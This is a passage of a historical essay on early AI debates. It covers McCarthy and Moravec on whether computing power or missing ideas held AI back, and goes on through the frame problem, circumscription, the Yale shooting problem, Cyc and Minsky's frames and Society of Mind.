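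McCarthy also rejected what he took to be an argument for neural networks from the fact that animals have them. He wrote that evolution can reach only some of the possible designs, and that nature had only recently evolved a way of making improvements by design, presumably people. He then wondered whether Moravec had only been comparing nerves with hormones, and Moravec's essay supports this second reading. The remark about evolution matters more for the estimates, because a calculation from the brain gives the power needed to do the job roughly as the brain does it, and an engineer might find a way that needs less. Moravec had argued that neurons must be efficient because an animal has to feed them, but he also supposed that something equivalent to a human being could be "vastly smaller and more efficient".

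McCarthy asked for evidence of Moravec's suggestion that squid communicate by their light displays. He called the suggestion that sperm whales and squid might wage an intelligent conflict "far out", and he disagreed that people are probably not the most intelligent individuals on the planet. He also thought that evolution had spent most of its two billion years on lower forms of life, perhaps on cells that had not yet developed sex. This does not weaken Moravec's case, because it leaves less time for intelligence to evolve and so makes intelligence look easier to produce.

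McCarthy said he shared the general optimism but called one sentence in the essay "simply false". Moravec had written that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the speed of the machines made them impractical. The essay's analogy with flight depends on that claim. Extra power helps someone who already has a wing, even a bad one, and McCarthy denied that AI had an equivalent. Moravec kept the sentence word for word in the 1978 version.

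### Why was there no slow program?

McCarthy's last comment turned Moravec's own figures against him. He put it in a few lines, and with the steps filled in the argument runs as follows:

1. By Moravec's figures, the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations to each picture.
2. A PDP-10 takes 160 seconds over each operation, so it could do the whole thousand in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.
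3. A slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one, only later.
4. If researchers had the right method and lacked only speed, a PDP-10 could therefore spend two days on one picture and then see in it what a person sees.
5. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and no such program existed.
6. Researchers therefore did not have the right method.

On the KL-10, a newer model, the time would fall to 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, so the brute-force solution "should be demonstrable". McCarthy left out Moravec's saving for operations that a program can skip, though he thought the true saving was larger than Moravec allowed. Including Moravec's figure would have strengthened his point, since it cuts the time for one picture to less than three hours on the PDP-10 and about half an hour on the KL-10.

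The third step is the easiest to doubt. Moravec had said that a PDP-10 could process a picture of a million points "if storage constraints permitted it". By his count the machine's main memory held 9.4 million bits, so a single picture with nine bits per point would nearly fill it, leaving no room for the results of a thousand operations. A program could keep the results on disk, but each operation would then take much longer than 160 seconds. This makes the figure of 44 hours less reliable, but it doesn't support the claim that a solution was known, since someone who knew one could have tried it on a smaller picture.

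A more serious difficulty is that the argument includes the time needed to run the program but not the time needed to develop it. Suppose a programmer tests each change on twenty pictures, in line with Moravec's experience that he needed tens of them. At McCarthy's 32,000 seconds a picture, one test on the KL-10 takes more than a week, and a thousand tests take twenty years. With Moravec's saving, the thousand tests take about fifteen months if nobody else uses the computer. Moravec reckoned that sharing a machine left each user about a tenth of its power, which would turn the fifteen months into more than twelve years. One would therefore expect the program to be missing whether researchers lacked a method or had one within reach that took many trials to get right.

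A program that had to learn from a million pictures before it could recognise anything would take about sixty years on the KL-10, at half an hour a picture. Until then its output would look much like that of a program that would never work. The absence of a slow program that sees is therefore no evidence against methods that depend on long training. This is the most damaging difficulty, but neither McCarthy nor Moravec raised it in 1976, because both were discussing operations that people had designed.

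Researchers did sometimes demonstrate an ability slowly, as Moravec eventually did with his Cart. In his 1980 thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*, he reported that it was reliable over short runs and moved one metre every ten to fifteen minutes. According to Stanford Magazine's *Stanford's Robotic History*, it took five hours to cross a room full of chairs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave two later cases. Programs running at 10 MIPS had found three-dimensional objects in clutter in about an hour, a task he thought would need 10,000 MIPS to run at a practical speed. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, and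 it is hard to imagine anyone in 1976 starting it without knowing that it would succeed. Moravec wrote that there were no slow demonstrations of harder tasks because "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small".

McCarthy's argument therefore refutes the sentence he called false, because if the solution to vision had been known, somebody could have shown it working on one picture. It does not count against Moravec's larger claim that faster machines would help researchers find solutions, which McCarthy had already granted might be true. Nor does it support McCarthy's own belief that the computers of the time were enough, for which he gave no argument in these comments.

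### How far apart were they?

Moravec also conceded that much of the million-fold gap came from using a general-purpose computer, which does one small step at a time and leaves most of its parts idle. He thought far fewer PDP-10s would be needed if someone rewired their components for vision, and in 1978 he added "perhaps only one!" He calculated that 100,000 switching devices, each changing state in a ten-millionth of a second, could in principle produce 10¹² bits a second, one-fortieth of his figure for the whole brain. But he thought designing such a machine would take too much human effort, so he preferred to run inefficient programs on more powerful computers.

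Moravec and McCarthy both expected machines to reach human-level intelligence. Both thought a sufficiently clever design might need far less computing power than Moravec was asking for, but allowed that a million-fold increase might lie on the quickest route. They disagreed about how researchers would discover the design. Moravec complained that influential people in the field wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, in which someone first finds the laws and the construction then follows easily. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had first looked for universal laws of rocket construction. This description fits McCarthy's jokes about Einsteins well but his remark about the shortest path badly.

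### From 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second

Moravec went on revising his estimate of the brain. His first figure was about 10¹² operations per second, or a million computers of 1 MIPS each. In the 1980s he dropped the count of neurons switching on and off and started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood what it does and had written programs that do something similar. The calculation he published in 1998 has four steps:

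- The retina reports on edges and movement at a million points of the image.
- A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such report, which makes 10⁸ instructions for one image.
- The retina handles about ten images a second, so it does the work of 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it does the work of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

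The weakest step is the last one, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, used the same 10⁹ for the retina but gave 10¹³ for the whole brain. He later explained that he had first scaled by the number of neurons and then switched to volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Using the counts he gave in 1998, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the ratio is only 1,000 and the estimate falls back to 10¹². The hundredfold rise came from the choice of scaling method, since the retina measurement stayed the same.

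Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 paper, objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, and that the dense network of the cortex may compute much more. He also thought the neuron counts meant that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, though the counts he cited make it too large by that much. His separate estimate, from signals passing between groups of cortical neurons, came to 10¹⁶. Moravec answered that counting neural events was not a very useful way to measure computation, though he had reached his own first figure that way. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in *Brain limits*, also started from the retina and got between 10¹² and 10¹⁴. He noted the good agreement with Moravec, but some agreement is expected because both made the same assumption about the retina.

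Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one chess position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make him and Deep Blue evenly matched, as they nearly were. But Moravec had no independent reason for choosing one thirtieth, and could have chosen one third if his estimate for the brain had been ten times lower.

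Even the lowest of these figures is a million times the speed of a PDP-10, so they all count against the idea that an old computer could do what the brain does in the same way. They do not set a minimum speed for every possible program, which would be needed to refute McCarthy.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec also drew evidence from the history of the field. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Spending on each machine fell about as fast as computer prices, and the number of research groups grew. The prices below come from his 1998 paper and from a summary of his book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*.

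| Period | Typical AI computer | Rough price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

These are round numbers. McCarthy estimated that the KL-10 was five times as fast as the older PDP-10, while by Moravec's figures it was only about one and a half times as fast. An uncertainty of a few times is small compared with a factor of a hundred thousand. The largest scientific computers of the late 1970s were about a hundred times faster than a PDP-10, but few people in AI other than chess programmers could use one.

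After 1990 the power of AI computers roughly doubled each year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, take dictation and drive. Moravec thought 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, as the Cart had done, but that following a road took about 100 MIPS, a hundred times what McCarthy had allowed for all of driving. He also saw methods change as computing power grew. At 1 MIPS the best programs were carefully crafted by hand. The 10 MIPS text readers of the late 1980s still relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but above 100 MIPS some readers learned typefaces from examples.

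Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, was not convinced that speed explained the pattern. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these fields seemed to depend on computing power. He argued that they had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where progress need not follow the speed of the machine. Moravec replied that McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get intelligence from the conscious surface of thought, when most thought is unconscious and needs enormous speed as well as enormous knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he granted that if researchers suddenly received vast power, "other bottlenecks would come to the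 fore". He still thought that, for the present, computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

Hanson had also asked how much power the best-equipped AI researchers had between 1960 and 1990. Moravec replied that only a few exceptional areas had supercomputers. In 1976 he had blamed the shortage of computing power on wishful thinking, snobbery and the fear that admitting it would put off funders. Now he called the attitude of "McCarthy and others" a minor reason, though they had passed it on to generations of students. The main reason was money, since everything the field had spent on computers over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer. Cheaper special machines had disappointed. In 1992 he tried for months to fit a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the power of his desktop computer. If he was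 right about the money, the founders' confidence in old hardware did less harm than he had once supposed, because they could not have bought much more computing power anyway.

Moravec illustrated what he meant by a pacing factor with a simple model. A thousand researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the power that a given sum buys doubles every year. They succeed in year 20. If the funders dismiss all but ten researchers and spend the money on computers for those who remain, each has a hundred times the power, and they reach the required level in year 14. Moravec did not believe that ten people could finish by then, because progress depended on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model needed to include the number of trials the work would take. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's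 way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec's only figure for the number of trials was an upper limit from evolution, which he thought had produced human intelligence in at most 10¹⁸ experiments in survival.

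## McCarthy's missing ideas: common sense expressed in logic, 1963 to 2007

Neither Moravec nor McCarthy offered a good figure for the number of trials it would take to reach human-level AI, but McCarthy did describe what he thought was missing. He wanted a way to write down common sense, the everyday knowledge and reasoning of any young child, so that a program could use it in whatever situation came up. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) called understanding common sense the key problem facing artificial intelligence.

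McCarthy's main example was Mycin, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood. In its own field it scored about as well as specialists. But when a user reported that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, Mycin recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before then. Mycin had terms for bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics but none for illness, death or doctors, so a faster computer would not have improved its advice.

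Mycin stored its knowledge as rules, each pairing a pattern to look for with an action to take. McCarthy doubted that such rules could express ordinary facts. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain a noise or a silence. A rule like Mycin's ties the fact to one procedure. McCarthy wanted to state facts in sentences that did not specify how to use them.

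In the discussion after the lecture he took up a remark by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that the job would take 300 years. McCarthy replied that entering data was not what would take the time. "Conceptual advances are required", he said, as they were between 1900 and nuclear energy. He asked whether AI in 1983 was like physics in 1900, or like physics in 1938, when experimenters had already split the uranium nucleus and misread their results. He would be very surprised, he said, if somebody had already done the decisive experiment in AI. (He also had Ernest Rutherford declaring nuclear energy impossible in 1938, the year after Rutherford died, but the analogy survives the slip.)

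### Moving a block

McCarthy thought the most obvious common-sense knowledge concerned situations that change when something happens. In 1963 he began developing the situation calculus, a way of writing such knowledge in logic. He and the logician Patrick Hayes described it at length in 1969. A situation is the state of the world at some moment. The expression result(e, s) stands for the situation that follows when event e happens in situation s.

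Suppose that a red block A and a blue block B are on a table, and that a program knows one rule about moving:

location(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l

Suppose a program has the rule that after somebody moves x to place l, x is at l. If somebody moves block A to the top of block B, the program can deduce that A is now on top of B. It cannot deduce that A is still red or that B is still on the table, because the rule covers only the location of the thing moved. The programmer has to add that moving one block leaves the other blocks in place and does not change any block's colour, that painting a block does not move it, and so on. McCarthy and Hayes called these additions frame axioms, and the need for so many of them is the frame problem. A program that knew fifty kinds of action and a hundred changeable properties could need nearly 5,000 of them.

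Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, gave a more everyday example. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, a program cannot deduce that he is still awake without another axiom. That axiom would sometimes be false, because people can fall asleep during breakfast.

### Jumping to conclusions

People assume that things stay as they are unless there is some reason for them to change. Ordinary logic cannot work this way because it is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of facts still follows when someone adds more facts. A proof from the smaller set is also a proof from the larger one, because it uses only facts that are in both. McCarthy gave an everyday example of reasoning that is not monotonic. Someone who knows that he has a car may decide to ask him for a lift, drop the idea on learning that the car is at the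 garage, and take it up again on learning that it will be ready in half an hour, though none of the new facts contradicts the old ones.

The same difficulty affects the conditions for an action. *Circumscription*, McCarthy's 1980 paper, uses the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined a dunce who suggests crossing by a bridge, since the puzzle does not rule one out. When bridges are forbidden, the dunce proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he is shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Nobody could list every such qualification in advance. McCarthy also doubted that probabilities would help, because people settle on the normal reading without considering sea monsters, let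 alone estimating how likely they are.

His proposal, circumscription, was a rule for assuming that the only things with some property are those that must have it, given the facts. If A is a sentence containing the property P, the circumscription of P in A is

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and ∀x means "for every x". Φ is any property, and A(Φ) is the sentence A with Φ replacing P. The formula means that if Φ meets every condition the facts impose on P, and everything with Φ also has P, then everything with P has Φ. The only things with P are therefore those that the facts require to have it.

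Minsky told the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1982 that logic was unsuitable for common sense, and gave the flight of birds as his example. Birds fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions that someone may think of. McCarthy (1982), in *A Bird Can Fly*, took up the challenge. With one exception instead of his three, and with "grounded" for his "prevented from flying", the program's facts are:

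1. Every bird that is not grounded can fly.
2. Every penguin is grounded.
3. Nothing grounded can fly.
4. Every penguin is a bird.

The program finds out what is grounded by circumscribing that property in fact 2, trying "is a penguin" for Φ. The first condition in the brackets becomes "every penguin is a penguin", which is trivially true. The other becomes "every penguin is grounded", which is fact 2. Both conditions hold, so the formula implies that everything grounded is a penguin.

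McCarthy's own bird, Tweety, was a canary, but suppose the program is told only that Tweety is a bird. The program then circumscribes "penguin" in the same way. Nothing in the facts forces anything to be a penguin, so it concludes that Tweety is not one. Tweety is therefore not grounded, and by fact 1 can fly. If somebody now adds that Tweety is a penguin, the program can no longer assume otherwise. Tweety is then grounded by fact 2 and cannot fly by fact 3, so adding a sentence has reversed the program's conclusion although nobody removed any earlier ones.

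But the person using the method has to choose carefully what to include and what to let vary. If the circumscription also includes fact 1 and keeps fixed which things can fly, it implies that the grounded things are the penguins and any birds that cannot fly, which doesn't help someone trying to find out which birds can. McCarthy's solution was to let "can fly" vary while making "grounded" as small as possible. The program has to be told what to vary. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, proposed keeping these instructions in a separate "policy" database, an idea he called "admittedly somewhat unsatisfactory". He also conceded that circumscription can yield unwanted conclusions, for instance that there are no ostriches if nobody has mentioned one. The inference above that Tweety can fly depends on a conclusion of the same kind, that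 there are no penguins.

A person had also chosen the property to try for Φ. In the 1984 paper McCarthy found one of his substitutions by what he called "wishful thinking", and an interactive theorem prover then accepted the proof. He knew of no program that could do the equivalent search itself. His examples therefore don't show how much computing the search would take in a large store of facts. Old computers might have been too slow for it even if he had found the missing idea, though he believed they were fast enough.

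### The Yale shooting problem

The 1984 paper applied circumscription to the frame problem. McCarthy introduced a property ab, for "abnormal", and a general rule that an object keeps its location and colour through any event unless something about that event is abnormal. A program would then circumscribe ab, assuming as few abnormalities as possible. He wrote that his axioms solved the frame problem for moving and painting blocks.

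Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, tried the idea on a gun. Their axioms, in words, are:

- At the start a certain person is alive.
- After somebody loads the gun, it is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded and somebody fires it, the person is dead afterwards, and it is abnormal for being alive to survive that event.
- Any fact that holds before an event holds after it, unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

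Somebody loads the gun, waits, and then fires at the person. Everyone expects the person to die. But the axioms allow two courses of events:

| Case | After loading | After waiting | After firing | The abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | being alive ends with the shot |
| Unexpected | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded | alive | being loaded ends with the wait |

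In the unexpected case the gun unloads itself during the wait, and the shot does nothing. Each case contains one abnormality that cannot be removed without introducing another, so both are minimal. Circumscription supports only what is true in every minimal case, so the program fails to reach the obvious conclusion that the person dies, though it does not reach a wrong one. Hanks and McDermott got the same result from the default logic of Raymond Reiter, a Canadian logician, and from the non-monotonic logic that McDermott had devised with Jon Doyle. They concluded that these logics were inherently incapable of representing this kind of reasoning. A faster computer would not have helped, because both cases satisfy the axioms.

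In 1988 Yoav Shoham published a repair that prefers the case in which abnormalities come as late as possible. In the expected case nothing abnormal happens during the wait, so the rule picks that case. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, accepted that this works for predicting forwards, but only if nobody supplies facts about the future. Suppose there are three waits before the shot, and somebody reports that the person is alive afterwards. The gun must have become unloaded during one of the waits, and Shoham's rule picks the last one, though there is no more reason to suspect it than the other two.

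Reiter took a different approach in 1991, with one axiom for each property that can change. For example, the gun is loaded after an event if the event was a loading, or if the gun was already loaded and the event was neither a shot nor an unloading. It follows that a loaded gun stays loaded during a wait, and a hundred properties need a hundred such axioms instead of thousands. But whoever writes the axiom must list everything that can unload a gun, and must rewrite it after learning of another way.

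Without waiting for these repairs, McDermott turned against the wider programme in his next paper on the subject, *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987). In 1978 Hayes had called for an all-out effort to put everyday knowledge into logic, without the need to write programs at the same time, and his call had inspired a small community. Reichgelt (1987), reviewing the critique, listed the people who had held the position under attack and ended the list with "indeed Drew McDermott himself". Doyle, McDermott's former co-author, described the target as the views that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking, and in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1987) he largely agreed with McDermott. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared McDermott to the disillusioned Communist who outdoes the born conservative, though he thought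 McDermott too reasonable to fit the comparison exactly.

The shooting problem alone would hardly justify so large a retreat by McDermott, because within five years researchers had more than one solution to it. His broader complaint is harder to answer, since someone who remembers a face or guesses a motive does not seem to be deducing anything. McCarthy kept to the programme but spoke of it more modestly. In his notes on McDermott's critique (1986), he agreed that Hayes's version was on the wrong track, because its treatment of space and time got in the way of most common-sense physics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1988), he called the logical formalising of common sense "one path to human-level AI". Not everyone who worked on the repairs was satisfied with them. In the *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*, a contributor who had already written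 an article on the problems with solutions to the frame problem spoke of the "miserable state" of research on non-monotonic reasoning and action.

### Missionaries, oars and Jesus

In his later work McCarthy said that a good solution would have to represent facts in an "elaboration tolerant" way, meaning that someone can add to the facts or change them without starting over. He tested the idea on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which the computer scientist Saul Amarel had reduced to three digits, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank. The problem is then to get from 331 to 000 through permitted states. There are only 32 combinations of digits, so a student can easily write a program that finds the eleven crossings, and any computer of the 1950s could have run it.

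McCarthy then made up about twenty variations of the puzzle. In one there is an oar on each bank, and two people can cross only if the boat has both oars. In another, three missionaries can convert a lone cannibal. With four of each the puzzle has no solution, unless one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. A person can understand each change from one added sentence, but a programmer has to rebuild Amarel's program every time, which McCarthy called "education by brain surgery".

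This is McCarthy's clearest support for his claim about ideas. The calculation is tiny, and nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from an English description to the digits 331. His own formulas did not overcome this difficulty either. Changing the number of missionaries from three to four meant replacing particular threes in the axioms, and he wrote that a formalism as tolerant of changes as English, backed by human knowledge, was a goal "not achieved in this article". Others made some progress. *Beyond Minimizing Change* compared competing treatments of change and found that almost all let someone add a new effect of an action or drop a condition for it. A year after McCarthy's paper, *Elaboration Tolerance Through Object-Orientation* (2004) applied another logic to nineteen of his variations.

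### Heavy calculation as a sign of ignorance

The same view lies behind McCarthy's rule that when a program relies on heavy calculation, or does a task worse than people do, it is a sign that its designers don't understand the mechanisms "required to do the task efficiently". He gave Go and chess as examples. Human Go players divide a position into parts, analyse each part, and then work out how the parts affect one another. Programs could not do this, and in 2007 they still played Go very badly, which McCarthy called a "scandalous weakness". Human chess players also divide positions into parts, whereas chess programs treated the board as a whole and compensated with more calculation. He predicted that once researchers understood the mechanisms better, chess programs would reach human level with far less calculation.

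The word "efficiently" makes the rule weaker than it first appears. If a machine wins by enormous calculation, the rule implies only that its designers do not know a method that needs less calculation. It does not imply that such a method exists, let alone that it would run on a 1970 computer.

The rule also depends on how much calculation people do, and McCarthy seems to have counted only the part they notice. A grandmaster consciously considers few positions, but by Moravec's estimates Deep Blue did only about a thirtieth as much calculation as a whole brain could. By that measure, Kasparov could be said to have relied on brute force more than the machine did. McCarthy also argued that computers had "plenty of speed and memory" and could do some things that children learn only in their teens, but not some things that two-year-olds can do. He took this to mean that programmers had not understood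 the two-year-old's mechanisms. Moravec explained the same pattern by a lack of speed, since the brain needs most of its calculation for seeing and moving about. The pattern fits both explanations equally well.

### Lenat's answer: write down the facts

To solve the variation with Jesus, a program needs not only a good logic but also the fact that he walked on water, which no rule of reasoning will supply. Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, concluded that programs lacked millions of ordinary facts of this sort, not speed or a conceptual breakthrough, and that people should start entering them. In 1984 he began the Cyc project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and in the 1990s he moved it to a separate company, Cycorp, which he ran until he died in 2023. McCarthy had told Dreyfus's audience that data entry was not the problem, but Lenat held that it was most of the problem.

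Cyc's staff write each fact or rule by hand as a sentence in a formal language descended from the logic McCarthy used. They sort the sentences into contexts that should each be internally consistent, so that what is true in a novel need not contradict what is true outside it. Cyc borrowed the idea of default rules with exceptions. Speed was a problem even for Lenat's approach when the program had to use what it knew, because a general theorem prover was far too slow on so large a collection. Cycorp had to build many special-purpose reasoning modules to get answers in a reasonable time.

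Lenat hoped that after enough hand-coding Cyc would know enough to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In *Cyc*, a history of the project based on archives, Yuxi Liu (2025) put the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. There were more than a hundred times as many assertions as the rules Lenat had estimated, and the labour was nearly six times his estimate and two-thirds of the 3,000 person-years that Turing had allowed his sixty programmers.

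Liu judged the project a failure as a route to general intelligence. Cycorp had sold systems to customers, but it kept most of its work private, and Liu found no public evidence that Cyc had ever begun to learn for itself as Lenat expected. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring what Cyc does well. In 2007 McCarthy judged Cyc less harshly, saying that it held "a large but spotty collection of common sense facts" and that the field still needed new ideas.

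Forty years of work on Cyc suggest that more was missing than labour, at least labour done by hand. Lenat could always have replied that the collection was still too small, since he never named a size at which he would concede that the approach had failed. Cyc's record also doesn't show that McCarthy was looking for the right missing idea. Cyc used a version of McCarthy's logic, and language models, which later did far better on tests of common sense, got their facts from text by a method that neither man had proposed.

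## Minsky's missing idea: many methods under one organisation, 1974 to 2010

Minsky agreed with McCarthy that programs lacked common sense, but he thought it was a mistake to look for one right way to represent knowledge. He believed that every method gets stuck on some kinds of problem. He therefore thought AI needed a heterogeneous architecture, a design that combines different methods and representations under some organising part, detects when one method is failing and switches to another.

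### The robot that copied block buildings

In the late 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students built a robot with a television camera and a mechanical hand, which copied structures made of children's blocks. Minsky (1996) recalled in *Smart Machines* that each researcher at first tried to perfect one way of seeing. One program looked for the edges of a block and pieced them together, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others were only decoration on the surface. Another classified surfaces by texture and shading, which also worked only some of the time. The group eventually made the robot more robust by combining several methods, though neither it nor its successors were ever really reliable.

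The robot needed hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp. *Examining the Society of Mind* quotes Minsky crediting this experience, "more than anything we'd learned about psychology", with leading him and Papert to their theory of the mind. The experience is weaker evidence for that theory than he thought, because combining poor methods usually helps even if there is one good method that nobody has found yet.

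### Entering a room

*A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) proposed a form of memory for the knowledge that such a machine would need. It defined a frame as a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. The top of the frame holds what is always true of the situation. Below this are slots for details, with conditions on what may fill them. Each slot normally starts with a default, which stays until something better replaces it. For example, someone who hears that John kicked a ball will imagine a ball of some size and colour, though nobody has mentioned either.

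His main example was a person entering a room:

1. The door usually gives enough information for the person to expect a room and not a landscape, so they select a room frame before going in. The simplest one is like the inside of a box, with slots for the walls. If they know the room, many slots are already full.
2. They look for a landmark. The easiest to find is the line where the wall meets the floor, because it should be horizontal and below eye level, with a different texture on each side.
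3. If they cannot find the line quickly, there may be a large object in the way, or the room may not be a normal one, and they have to consider giving up the frame.
4. If they find it, they look for the corners at its ends and the vertical edges that rise from them. They can then guess the size and shape of the room and switch to a frame that fits it better.
5. Smaller frames help to settle doubtful cases. An object in the middle of the view might be on the far wall or standing on the floor in front of it. A clock is plausible only on the wall, and a person is almost certainly standing on the floor.

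When the person moves, they switch to another frame that shares many slots with the old one, so they only need to work out what has newly come into view.

Defaults do the same job as circumscription, which McCarthy proposed six years later. A frame for birds can have "can fly" as a default, and a program that learns that Tweety is a penguin replaces that default. The program doesn't have to prove anything, but it has no guarantee of being right. Minsky accepted this, and expected a mind based on frames to reason that if most A's are B's and most B's are C's, then most A's are C's. This is sometimes false, but he thought that people reason this way too.

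Minsky also used frames to make an argument about computing power. He thought people see quickly because they retrieve large, ready-made structures from memory, and that parallel processing had limited use in the higher stages of thought. Most thinkers outside AI, he wrote, believed that only a process working on the whole scene at once could explain the speed. If he was right, a slow computer with a well-organised memory might do much of what seemed to need a fast one. But he granted that parallel processing would obviously help in detecting simple features such as texture and depth. Moravec's 1976 estimate for vision counted exactly this kind of work, so frames did not reduce it.

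Minsky included an "Apology!" in the paper for describing structures without the processes that would use them. He admitted that he wrote as though it were obvious how the parts of a frame attach to one another, and added "it is not". Other researchers built some of what he had left out. Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd described their knowledge representation language KRL in a 1977 paper, which is on the University at Buffalo's *Frames* reading list. MIT's Frame Representation Language supported a scheduling program called NUDGE, according to the *FRL* entry in HOPL, a catalogue of programming languages. Both languages gave programmers a convenient way to store facts, but a machine that could recognise any room would also have needed thousands of frames and a reliable way to find the right one.

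### Builder and its helpers

*The Society of Mind* (1986) extended the idea of many small programs to the whole mind. In the book's *Prologue*, Minsky used the word "agent" for a process that can do only some simple thing that needs no thought. He proposed that agents produce intelligence when they are joined together in certain special ways. His example in *The World of Blocks* is a child making a tower. An agent called Builder is in charge, but the job is too complicated for any one agent. In *Hierarchies* he set out the chain of command:

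- Builder turns on Begin, which chooses a place for the tower, Add, which adds a block, and End, which decides when the tower is high enough.
- Add turns on Find, Put and Get.
- These turn on agents such as Move and Grasp, and the chain continues down to the many small agents that move the arm, hand and finger joints.

Builder itself only switches on other agents. Minsky called a group of agents an "agency" when considering what they do together. Builder and its helpers are an agency that can build towers, though no single agent in it can.

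So far this resembles an ordinary computer program that calls on smaller programs, but Minsky also claimed that the parts are of very different kinds. His doctoral student Push Singh quoted the book's definition of common sense in *The Open Mind Common Sense Project*. According to this definition, an expert's skill may draw on a great deal of knowledge but usually needs only a few types of representation, whereas common sense needs many. This would explain why programs could play chess before they could match a small child, though it is no better supported than McCarthy's and Moravec's explanations of this.

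In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) had already given a simpler example of why it helps to have several representations. A child can tell that there are three things by counting them aloud, by matching them one to one with a standard set of three, or, for small numbers, by recognising a familiar shape. None of these is the real meaning of "three", but a child who knows all of them can switch to another when one fails. Minsky contrasted this with mathematics, where people build long chains of definitions so that they notice at once if anything goes wrong.

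### Critics and selectors

If a mind has many methods, something has to choose among them. Minsky took this up in *The Emotion Machine* (2006). In a draft chapter, Minsky (2005), in *Part VII. Thinking*, described two kinds of process. A critic detects a certain type of problem, and a selector then turns on a "way to think" that may suit it. He gave these rules as an example:

- If a problem seems familiar, reason by analogy.
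- If it seems unfamiliar, change how you are describing it.
- If it still seems too difficult, divide it into parts.
- If it seems too complex, replace it with a simpler one.
- If nothing else works, ask someone for help.

Several critics may respond at once. Minsky suggested choosing the critic with the highest priority, the strongest response or the most specific advice, or letting them compete. He expected all of these policies to fail in complicated cases, so he added critics that watch the other critics. If too many critics respond, the mind should describe the problem in more detail, and if too few respond, it should use a more abstract description. After a series of failures, it should switch to a different set of critics.

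He arranged these processes in six levels: instinctive reactions, learned reactions, deliberative thinking, reflective thinking, self-reflective thinking and self-conscious emotions. A person might use deliberative thinking to plan a tower, for example, and reflective thinking to examine why the plan failed.

The theory led Minsky to an unusual account of emotion. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had described a patient called Elliot, who still seemed intelligent after an operation on a brain tumour but might spend a whole day reading one of the documents he was supposed to sort. Elliot also showed no emotion, and Damasio suggested that this might contribute to his poor decisions. Minsky thought it could be the other way round. If emotional states are ways to think that critics turn on, then damage to the critics would leave Elliot unable to change his approach and take away his emotions.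 Both accounts fit what Damasio observed, and Minsky gave no test to distinguish them.
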